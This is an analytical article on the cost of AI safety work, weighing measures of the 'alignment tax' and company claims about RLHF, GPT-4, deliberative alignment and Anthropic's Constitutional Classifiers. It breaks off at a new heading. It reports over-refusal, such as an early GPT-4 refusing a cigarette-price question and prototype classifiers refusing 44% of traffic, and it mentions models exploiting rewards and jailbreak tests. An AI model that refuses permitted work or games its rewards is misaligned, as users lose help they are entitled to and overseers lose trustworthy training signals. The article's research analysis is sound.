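# How perceived safety costs have shaped AI companies' decisions and public claims

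## What safety costs an AI developer, and how the cost is measured

A safety cost is anything a developer gives up to make a model safe or keep it safe, such as some of the model's ability, computing power, time, users or revenue. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have described safety work inconsistently, sometimes as an improvement to the product, sometimes as a minor expense, and sometimes as a heavy sacrifice. Public argument often confuses what safety costs with what a company says it costs and what the company does because of it.

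### From raw model to product

Safety costs can arise at several stages of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey for policymakers, divides the process into stages, beginning with data collection. In pretraining, a neural network learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Developers who want to keep weapons knowledge out of a model can filter the data before pretraining, but filtering takes labour and can remove useful science along with dangerous material.

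A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights until its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters mark down dangerous answers as well as useless ones, the same process trains for both safety and helpfulness, so the cost of one is hard to separate from the cost of the other. The company pays for the raters and the computing. The model may also become less capable, or refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

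Testing mostly takes staff and calendar time. The developer then adds safeguards such as safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity for dangerous content. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they caught some harmless requests. The safeguards also took staff time, and in the month before the launch Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on them.

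Safety costs continue after release. One measure is monitoring overhead, the computing a developer uses to monitor a model as a share of the computing the model itself uses. Customers can bear some of the burden too. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. This condition might drive away firms with strict privacy rules.

### The alignment tax

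Researchers usually call these costs the "alignment tax", meaning the extra cost of a safe model compared with a less safe alternative. Papers on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, often call it a safety tax. In an early experimental study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They described a general concern that alignment may impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than raw or unaligned ones. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), defines the tax more broadly as "an additional cost for aligning the model".

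Askell and colleagues tested a very light form of alignment. They wrote fourteen conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and compared models' test scores with and without this text placed before each task. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the added text, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the added text lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size, and changing the question format affected scores far more.

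One intervention therefore produced an alignment tax on some models and a bonus on others. Such a bonus, in which safety work makes the model better or more useful, is also called a negative alignment tax. The result is little evidence about heavier methods, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment work might well impose a tax. Their test scores also don't reflect the resources the intervention uses. Its fourteen conversations take up room in the text a model can consider at one time, and the model has to process them at every use. The researchers trained the model to behave as though the conversations were there, which replaces the repeated processing with one-time training.

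Even so, the benchmark comparison has become the usual measure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

In the paper's notation, the tax is Δ = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D), where Φ is the score, D is the set of tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after safety training. A model whose score falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4 points, and one whose score rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3.

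The measured tax depends on what D contains and on which model is used as the "before" model. If D doesn't test chemistry, the tax won't include any loss of chemistry ability. Sun and colleagues define the "before" model as the pretrained model, but they ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Alibaba and Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. A tax measured from that starting point leaves out any ability the models gained or lost in the earlier tuning.

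In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) objects that researchers use "alignment tax" informally to mean a loss of some capability, and proposes a geometric definition instead. It treats safety and a given capability as two directions in the space of a model's internal activity. If the angle between them is α, the tax rate for that capability is cos²α. The rate ranges from 0, when the directions are at right angles and training can increase safety without affecting the capability, to 1, when they lie along the same line and neither can change without the other. Young hopes developers could measure the angle before training to learn which capabilities are at risk. The proposal is still theoretical, and it assumes that models encode safety and capability as straight directions. Because the cosine is squared, the rate also doesn't show whether a capability rises or falls as safety increases.

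### From lost points to computing, wages and months

Subtracting benchmark scores doesn't put a price on lost ability, and it leaves out wages and delays. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, addressed both problems in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Leike's "performance tax" is the loss of ability that the subtraction measures. The "development tax" covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it, and that most of this expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

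The "time-to-deployment tax" is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3. Leike estimated about three months for a later model, with the data and code already in place. He did not expect the saving to last, because people would struggle to judge the work of more capable models and developers would need new training methods.

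Leike measured lost performance by how much extra computing the safer model needs, when it is used, to regain its old score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems before safety training and 66 after. The company has it write two answers to each problem and keeps the better one, which brings the score back to 70. Every problem now takes twice the computing, so the four-point loss amounts to a tax of 100%.

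More generally, if a share p of tasks needs n answers instead of one, the tax is p × (n − 1). A model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks therefore has a tax of 30%, not the 40% in Leike's second example, because it would have written one of the four anyway. The conversion also leaves out the extra work of having someone or something pick the best answer, and it doesn't apply when a model refuses a legitimate request every time, because more attempts won't recover the loss.

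How much a tax matters depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, since its customers can easily switch to a competitor. But a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that a developer uses for alignment research. If such research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

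### The choice of baseline

Each of these measures compares a safe model with something else, called the baseline. Suppose a company adds a safety classifier to a chatbot and finds that the finished product completes 76 of 100 ordinary customer tasks (the numbers in this example are invented).

| Baseline | Tasks completed | Safety cost (baseline minus 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40 | −36 |
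| Helpful-only model (no safeguards) | 80 | 4 |
| Rival's product | 76 | 0 |
| No release at all | 0 | −76 |

The product is the same in each row, and the company could truthfully report a gain, a loss or no difference.

Comparing against the raw model makes safety work look better than it should, because most of the 36 tasks come from teaching the model to follow instructions, which any company selling a chatbot would do anyway. One reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, made this point. The post had cited, among other evidence, that GPT-4 is more useful than its base version. The commenter argued that the model would have been at least as capable if the raters had rewarded only helpfulness. Another commenter wanted the cost to reflect what the money could have achieved elsewhere. If the company in the table could have reached 84 tasks by spending its safety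 budget on coding skill, the cost is 8 tasks.

A helpful-only model is the cleanest baseline for measuring how much safeguards reduce performance, but outsiders rarely get to see one. The nearest public equivalent is a comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable, the version on general sale, has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of the release, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that affected tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap measures only the safeguards outside the weights, since both versions have the same safety training and any ability lost in training is missing from both scores. It is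 also unclear which safeguards, if any, Mythos had, because Anthropic describes it in one part of the card as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none.

Customers compare a product with the alternatives. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions, some of which hindered legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

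The comparison in the last row of the table is the most favorable to safeguards, and it is the right one if the company would otherwise not have released the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards in this way, as what allows the company to offer Fable to everyone. If a developer would have released the model anyway, the same safeguards only add to its costs.

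None of these baselines measures how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI, meaning one powerful enough to remake society, than a dangerous one. Another commenter on the negative-tax post distinguished this from how much alignment work detracts from the usefulness of AI. Alignment work can make AI more useful even if safe transformative AI is harder to build. For example, RLHF may make every chatbot on the market better, while the shortest route to a very powerful system may still be an unsafe one. The post's writers agreed that a gain in capability from alignment research does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. A company that reports that safety work improved its current product has therefore not shown that safety will take little extra effort later on.

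### Where companies state the cost

Companies make claims about the cost of safety in several kinds of document, including launch announcements for customers and research papers for other researchers. The papers present a method and its results, often using small models that anyone can download, and the people who write them choose the baseline.

A system card is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Earlier ones were often called model cards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics including dangerous capabilities, behaviour under attack and ordinary performance. It usually mentions the costs of safety indirectly, as when Anthropic concedes that its classifiers will continue to block "some benign or borderline uses".

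A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A company that adopts such a framework accepts a cost in principle, often before it knows how large the cost will be.

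Testimony is the evidence company representatives give to lawmakers, usually about a bill. They discuss what a rule would cost the whole industry, and they normally have a view on whether it should pass.

Investor filings carry the most legal weight. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. Its "risk factors" section warns buyers of what could go wrong, and because investors can sue over omissions, lawyers have reason to list every cost they can think of. The ABC News (2026) report on the filing is headlined *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO*. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the company, concluded after a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that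 Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business.

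## The view that safety work pays for itself

The most optimistic view is that safety work gains a company more than it costs. If a safer model is also a better product, a company that cares only about competing will do the safety work anyway. The technical case rests largely on two papers from 2022 and 2023, one by Anthropic researchers and one by OpenAI researchers. Anthropic's chief executive also makes a commercial argument that responsible companies win staff and customers, and that rivals copy them to keep up.

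### Anthropic's alignment bonus

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training makes a model less capable. For large models, their answer was "an almost-categorical no". This did not surprise them, because they thought "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability" and that large models can learn many skills at once.

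The team trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the last. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train against such replies. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The researchers used both sets of comparisons in RLHF and compared the resulting models with the pretrained ones.

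After RLHF, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse on standard tests of knowledge and language, some of them severely. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models beat their versions without RLHF when the prompt contained only the question, and roughly tied with them when it also included a few worked examples. RLHF also raised the large models' scores on a Python programming test, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. But the gains were modest, and a code model without RLHF did slightly better when its prompt included a couple of examples. RLHF seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use, which is still worth money to a company whose customers type a question and expect an answer.

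The penalty for small models may be partly due to the data. Nearly all the feedback concerned replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from conversations unlike their own. There is also a theoretical reason to expect size to matter. Under Young's geometric definition, given above, part of the tax shrinks as the model's internal dimension grows, while the rest depends on the structure of the data and never disappears. This would explain why large models lose less than small ones, but it wouldn't explain why they gain.

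*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later studies have found RLHF can reduce models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of such losses measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Two 2026 papers on safety methods make more modest claims than Anthropic did in 2022. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data, reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities" and expresses hope of removing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods that reduced failures such as deception while "largely preserving general capability".

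### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

OpenAI's evidence came from mathematics. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a developer who rewards only the final answer (outcome supervision) rewards the faulty reasoning too. Process supervision instead gives feedback on every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) considered process supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people have approved. They warned that outcome supervision could, at worst, produce models that learn to exploit the reward.

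OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics test, and paid people to mark each step as right, wrong or ambiguous. They used about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions, to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so a three-step solution with estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.405. For each test problem, the reward model picked the best of many candidate solutions. For comparison, the researchers used another reward model, trained only on which final answers were right, to pick solutions in the same way.

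The process-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such techniques, puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen, the process-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. Because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, the team also ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions, and process supervision again did better. In that experiment, the large process-trained model supplied the labels instead of humans.

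Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", which could encourage developers to adopt it. They did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. An earlier study of grade-school math problems had found process and outcome supervision about equally accurate. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference in results to their much larger supply of step-by-step feedback.

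That feedback was expensive, whereas a computer can check final answers automatically. In Leike's terms, the method had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax, and the paper's claim covers only the first. The experiment also measured mathematical accuracy, not safety. The reward model chose among finished solutions, and the researchers did not use it to train the model that wrote them. The argument that process supervision makes models safer was therefore reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

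The accuracy advantage of rewarding individual steps looks less secure than it did in 2023. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder than learning from steps, so any gap probably comes from the training algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes outcome rewards as cheap and scalable wherever a program can check the answer, and process rewards as harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to game. *VeriGate* (2026) says that reward models that grade steps can be biased, and aims to combine them with reliable checks of the final answer.

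In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge whether solutions were correct and rewarded it only for getting that verdict right. The model also got better at judging individual steps, without any step labels. A developer who wants only accuracy now has less reason to pay people to check reasoning, which weakens the hope that competition would spread that safer method.

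### The search for negative taxes

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, the 2024 forum post discussed above, proposed a strategy based on such results. It came from AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. The company thought nobody could realistically stop the enormous commercial pressure to build more powerful AI. The post argued that a safety method that weakens a model has to work against this pressure, so the best imaginable method would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and improve AI so much that every competitor had to use it.

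RLHF was their main example. Leading companies had all adopted it, they wrote, probably "not out of a heartfelt concern" about existential risk but because they could not compete without it. The writers conceded that RLHF probably won't work for much more powerful systems, that some trade-offs would remain, and that companies might pass off ordinary product improvements as safety work. They cited OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as the strongest evidence yet for process supervision, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it used process supervision to train o1.

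The post also reported a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Both statements are worded so strongly that someone who expects a large alignment tax could still reject them.

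A commenter raised a deeper objection, arguing that an AI agent with a goal of its own will always be worse at achieving it if it also has to serve someone else's. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, replied that this is why developers should build agents whose own goals include the welfare of others. He speculated that such agents, which nobody had built, might even be more capable, because other social skills may depend on the same design.

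Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, had made a related proposal in February 2024 under the name "alignment windfalls". A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its finances within three to twelve months. Elicit's examples included RLHF, tools for understanding what happens inside a model, and its own practice of breaking research tasks into small steps that people can check. Since companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about, Elicit wanted researchers to find and publicise more of them.

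This definition counts wages, computing and sales, which a benchmark score does not. It also shows how much safety work a profit-seeking company would leave undone. Elicit classed several kinds of safety work as taxes, including making models robust to unusual situations and stopping them from seeking power. It thought regulation could help too, by making unsafe approaches more expensive.

AE Studio took its argument to American policymakers in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025), which says that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". The post compares alignment to solar power, where sustained investment cut the price from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It lists ten papers as evidence, but they don't support so broad a claim. Several are mainly about getting more answers right, such as one that improves mathematical reasoning by training models to criticise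 wrong solutions. Another averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which reduces the loss of ability but doesn't produce a net gain. AE Studio proposed subsidies for companies that adopt good alignment methods, and a commenter asked whether the government could tell real safety work from capability work presented as safety.

### Which half of the training brings the gains?

The same problem affects the main example, RLHF. The commenter on the 2024 post who thought rewarding helpfulness alone would have worked at least as well also said that RLHF probably has a positive alignment tax in practice, since people often complain about refusals.

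The writers replied that developers can use some techniques for either safety or capability, while other techniques inherently improve both. They put RLHF in the second group. They said it accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base version, and that this difference goes far beyond whether the model refuses some requests. Their reply shows that RLHF as a whole is worth having, but it doesn't answer the objection, because they again made the comparison with the base model and the commenter was asking about a model trained only to be helpful.

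Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that judges who considered only helpfulness preferred models trained only on helpfulness data to those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Some early versions with too much harmlessness training told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. However, when workers compared the models' replies with those of professional writers, they preferred the combined model's replies 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's 51% of the time. The researchers suspected that the writers' unusual prompts explained this result.

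They also measured the conflict directly in the preference models, which learn to predict the workers' choices. Training minimises a combined error:

total error = helpfulness error + λ × harmlessness error

A larger λ puts more weight on harmlessness. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also came from how the team collected its data. Workers had marked the more harmful reply, so the models learned what to avoid but had few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues expected better data to help, but still thought that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

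The objection therefore looks right about harmlessness training, though the cost in these experiments was small for large models. It also undermines the argument from adoption, because a company can train for helpfulness alone. Competition can explain why every company uses RLHF, but not why any of them trains models to refuse dangerous requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes training models only on helpfulness feedback as a research step, then making them harmless by other means. OpenAI's InstructGPT, according to Bai and colleagues, had no harmlessness training at all.

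### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads the others to adopt it. His main example is hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

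This claim is weaker than saying that safety pays for itself. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Once rivals have copied a practice, it no longer helps the first company attract recruits, so that company gains less from the race as the race becomes more successful.

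There is little independent evidence on recruitment, but Anthropic's founding supports the idea that safety affects where people work. Fortune reports that its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. But the seven founders are a special case, and Amodei's account of later recruits is not independent, since he hired them.

In March 2026, Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported that Anthropic was taking more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, based on customer data from the payments firm Ramp. Ten weeks earlier it had been level with OpenAI, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60 to 40. VentureBeat, a technology news site, credited Anthropic's "safety obsession" for its appeal to businesses and reported that its business customers had grown from under 1,000 to over 300,000 in two years.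 But these figures don't show why customers chose Anthropic. They might have wanted a safer model, one that was better at programming, or a lower price. The rapid swing in Ramp's data is hard to attribute to safety, since Anthropic's reputation for it was already years old.

It is just as hard to show that rivals copied Anthropic because of market pressure. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the company, notes that other developers have published similar safety frameworks, but that the regulatory pressure they all face could also explain this. It also describes how Anthropic lost business by refusing to relax its safety restrictions on military use, which led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight.

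## The view that the cost is small

A more modest view is that safety does have a cost, but a small one that keeps falling as engineers work on it. On this view, safety doesn't need to win customers or recruits. Its cost only needs to be low enough that rivals gain little by skipping the work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, explains that an alignment tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned, and that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

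### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

To build InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers written by 40 contractors. The contractors also ranked competing answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for RLHF. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. These included DROP, which asks for counting and comparison based on a passage; SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer; HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description; and French-to-English translation.

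The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into RLHF. The new procedure rewarded the model for answers that people would rate highly, and also for predicting ordinary text from the pretraining data. In simplified form, it maximised:

objective = predicted rating + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

A larger γ puts more weight on keeping old abilities, and a value of 27.8 worked well for models of every size. The table shows scores for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included worked examples.

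| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in the old text recovered the whole loss on the first two tests and about three-quarters of it on the others. But on DROP with no worked examples in the prompt, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and mixing brought it back only to 15.2, so about 85% of the loss remained.

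The team also tried a simpler remedy on a small model, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. Even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the scores. The remedy that did work doubled the training time.

Even so, alignment used little computing compared with pretraining. OpenAI measured both in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day. Fine-tuning on the contractors' examples took 4.9 of these, RLHF with pretraining text took 60, and the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640:

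(4.9 + 60) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

This figure covers only the final training runs of the largest model, not the experiments, the reward model, the contractors' pay or the researchers' salaries. That helps explain why Leike's rough guess for the whole development cost was higher, at 5–20%. The money was well spent by OpenAI's commercial standard, because the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

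Most of this shows that teaching a model to follow instructions has a small cost. It is weak evidence about the cost of making a model refuse harmful requests, because InstructGPT had no harmlessness training.

### GPT-4's exam scores and its confidence

GPT-4 is a better test because OpenAI did train it to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that after ordinary RLHF, models still sometimes gave criminal advice and sometimes refused innocent requests. For example, when asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it could not help people obtain harmful products.

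OpenAI addressed this by having GPT-4 itself grade answers during training. The grader used a written rubric to sort each answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe and useful reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The finished model gave forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29% more often.

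To test how RLHF had affected GPT-4's abilities, OpenAI compared the pretrained model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others, but OpenAI concluded that RLHF did not significantly affect exam performance.

The exam comparison is good evidence that the model kept its knowledge, but weaker evidence about the cost of safety, because exam questions seldom resemble the requests that a model learns to refuse. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so a higher average from helpfulness training could cancel out a lower one from refusal training.

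The average also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer an 80% probability. The pretrained GPT-4 came close to this on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but OpenAI reports that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

An exam average doesn't reflect such damage, because a correct answer earns the same mark whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. But the loss could be expensive for a business that relies on a model's answers when its confidence is high and sends the other questions to an employee. It also makes the model less safe, since people need to know when not to trust it. Post-training did improve honesty in another respect. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the pretrained GPT-4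 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained version did much better.

### Teaching the rules directly

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes much of over-refusal to training methods. Under RLHF, a model is never given the company's safety rules. It has to infer them from a large number of graded examples, and then answer without time to think about borderline cases. If so, a company may be able to reduce over-refusal without making the model less cautious overall.

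Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model only to be helpful. It then gives the model safety-related requests together with the relevant rules, and records its reasoning and answers. OpenAI filters these records for quality, removes the rules from the prompts, and trains the model on the result, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that leads to answers in line with the rules. No one has to write or label the example answers, which keeps the development cost down.

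OpenAI used the method on o1 and compared it with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. StrongREJECT tested whether the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. XSTest tested whether they answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI reported a "Pareto improvement", meaning that o1 refused more harmful requests and also accepted more harmless ones.

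This result is important evidence for the view that costs are small, because it suggests that some over-refusal comes from poor judgment and will decline as models improve. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, and it was better at reasoning in general. The fairest baseline would have been the helpful-only model that OpenAI's procedure starts with, but the announcement doesn't include it. The announcement also omits scores for ordinary abilities and the amount of computing o1 uses to reason about the rules.

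The method may also work less well when a developer uses a strong model to make a weaker one safer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), from the University of Maryland, found that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning were less safe and less useful overall than the stronger model. They could also keep unsafe behaviour from before the training. The researchers reduced the problem by generating several answers and ranking those that resembled the old behaviour lower. They report a minimal loss of usefulness, but by Leike's measure each additional answer adds 100% to the computing a request needs.

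### One safeguard from 44% to 0.05%

The best-documented fall in a safety cost is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made them. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. A language model generates many examples from the list, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

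The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. The team then described harmless subjects in more detail, adjusted the thresholds for blocking, varied the training examples more and built the classifiers from a smaller model. An improved version covering the same four kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Some of the improvement in refusals from 1.74% must be due to the narrower subject.

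Part of the improvement also came from the team's choice of thresholds. The team had set limits in advance, such as no more than 0.5 points of extra false alarms on one collection of conversations, and picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A company can nearly always reduce refusals by accepting weaker protection, so a low refusal rate is an engineering achievement only if the protection remains strong. The improved classifiers also stopped more of the attacks in Anthropic's tests than the prototype did.

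Sharma and colleagues wrote that these costs "maintain deployment viability". A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the same company with several of the same researchers, said that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They rebuilt the older design and tested three replacements:

| Design | Computing (older design = 100) | Traffic refused |
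|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the message and the reply together made the classifier more accurate but increased its compute by half. The researchers then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which uses about a third as much compute and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. Together, the two use about 43% (1/3 + 10%) of the compute needed to run the heavier one on everything. More efficient software and newer models provided the rest of the saving.

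The final design replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

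If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, a design that needs 3.5% as much computing would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1%, but for traffic on Claude Opus 4, while the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that is more expensive to run. Some safeguards add more, and OpenAI has reported a monitoring overhead of 20%.

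The new design refused about 32% less often than the rebuilt older design, with a refusal rate of 0.05% compared with 0.073%. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different traffic and cover different weapons. The last step in the table raised refusals slightly in exchange for an eightfold cut in computing.

These percentages don't include the work needed to achieve them. Anthropic paid outside testers $95,000 for attacking the prototype, the 2026 paper has 29 authors, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design alone. For a company with heavy traffic, though, a one-time development cost is easier to afford than a permanent 23.7% increase in computing.

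### Adding good examples to pretraining

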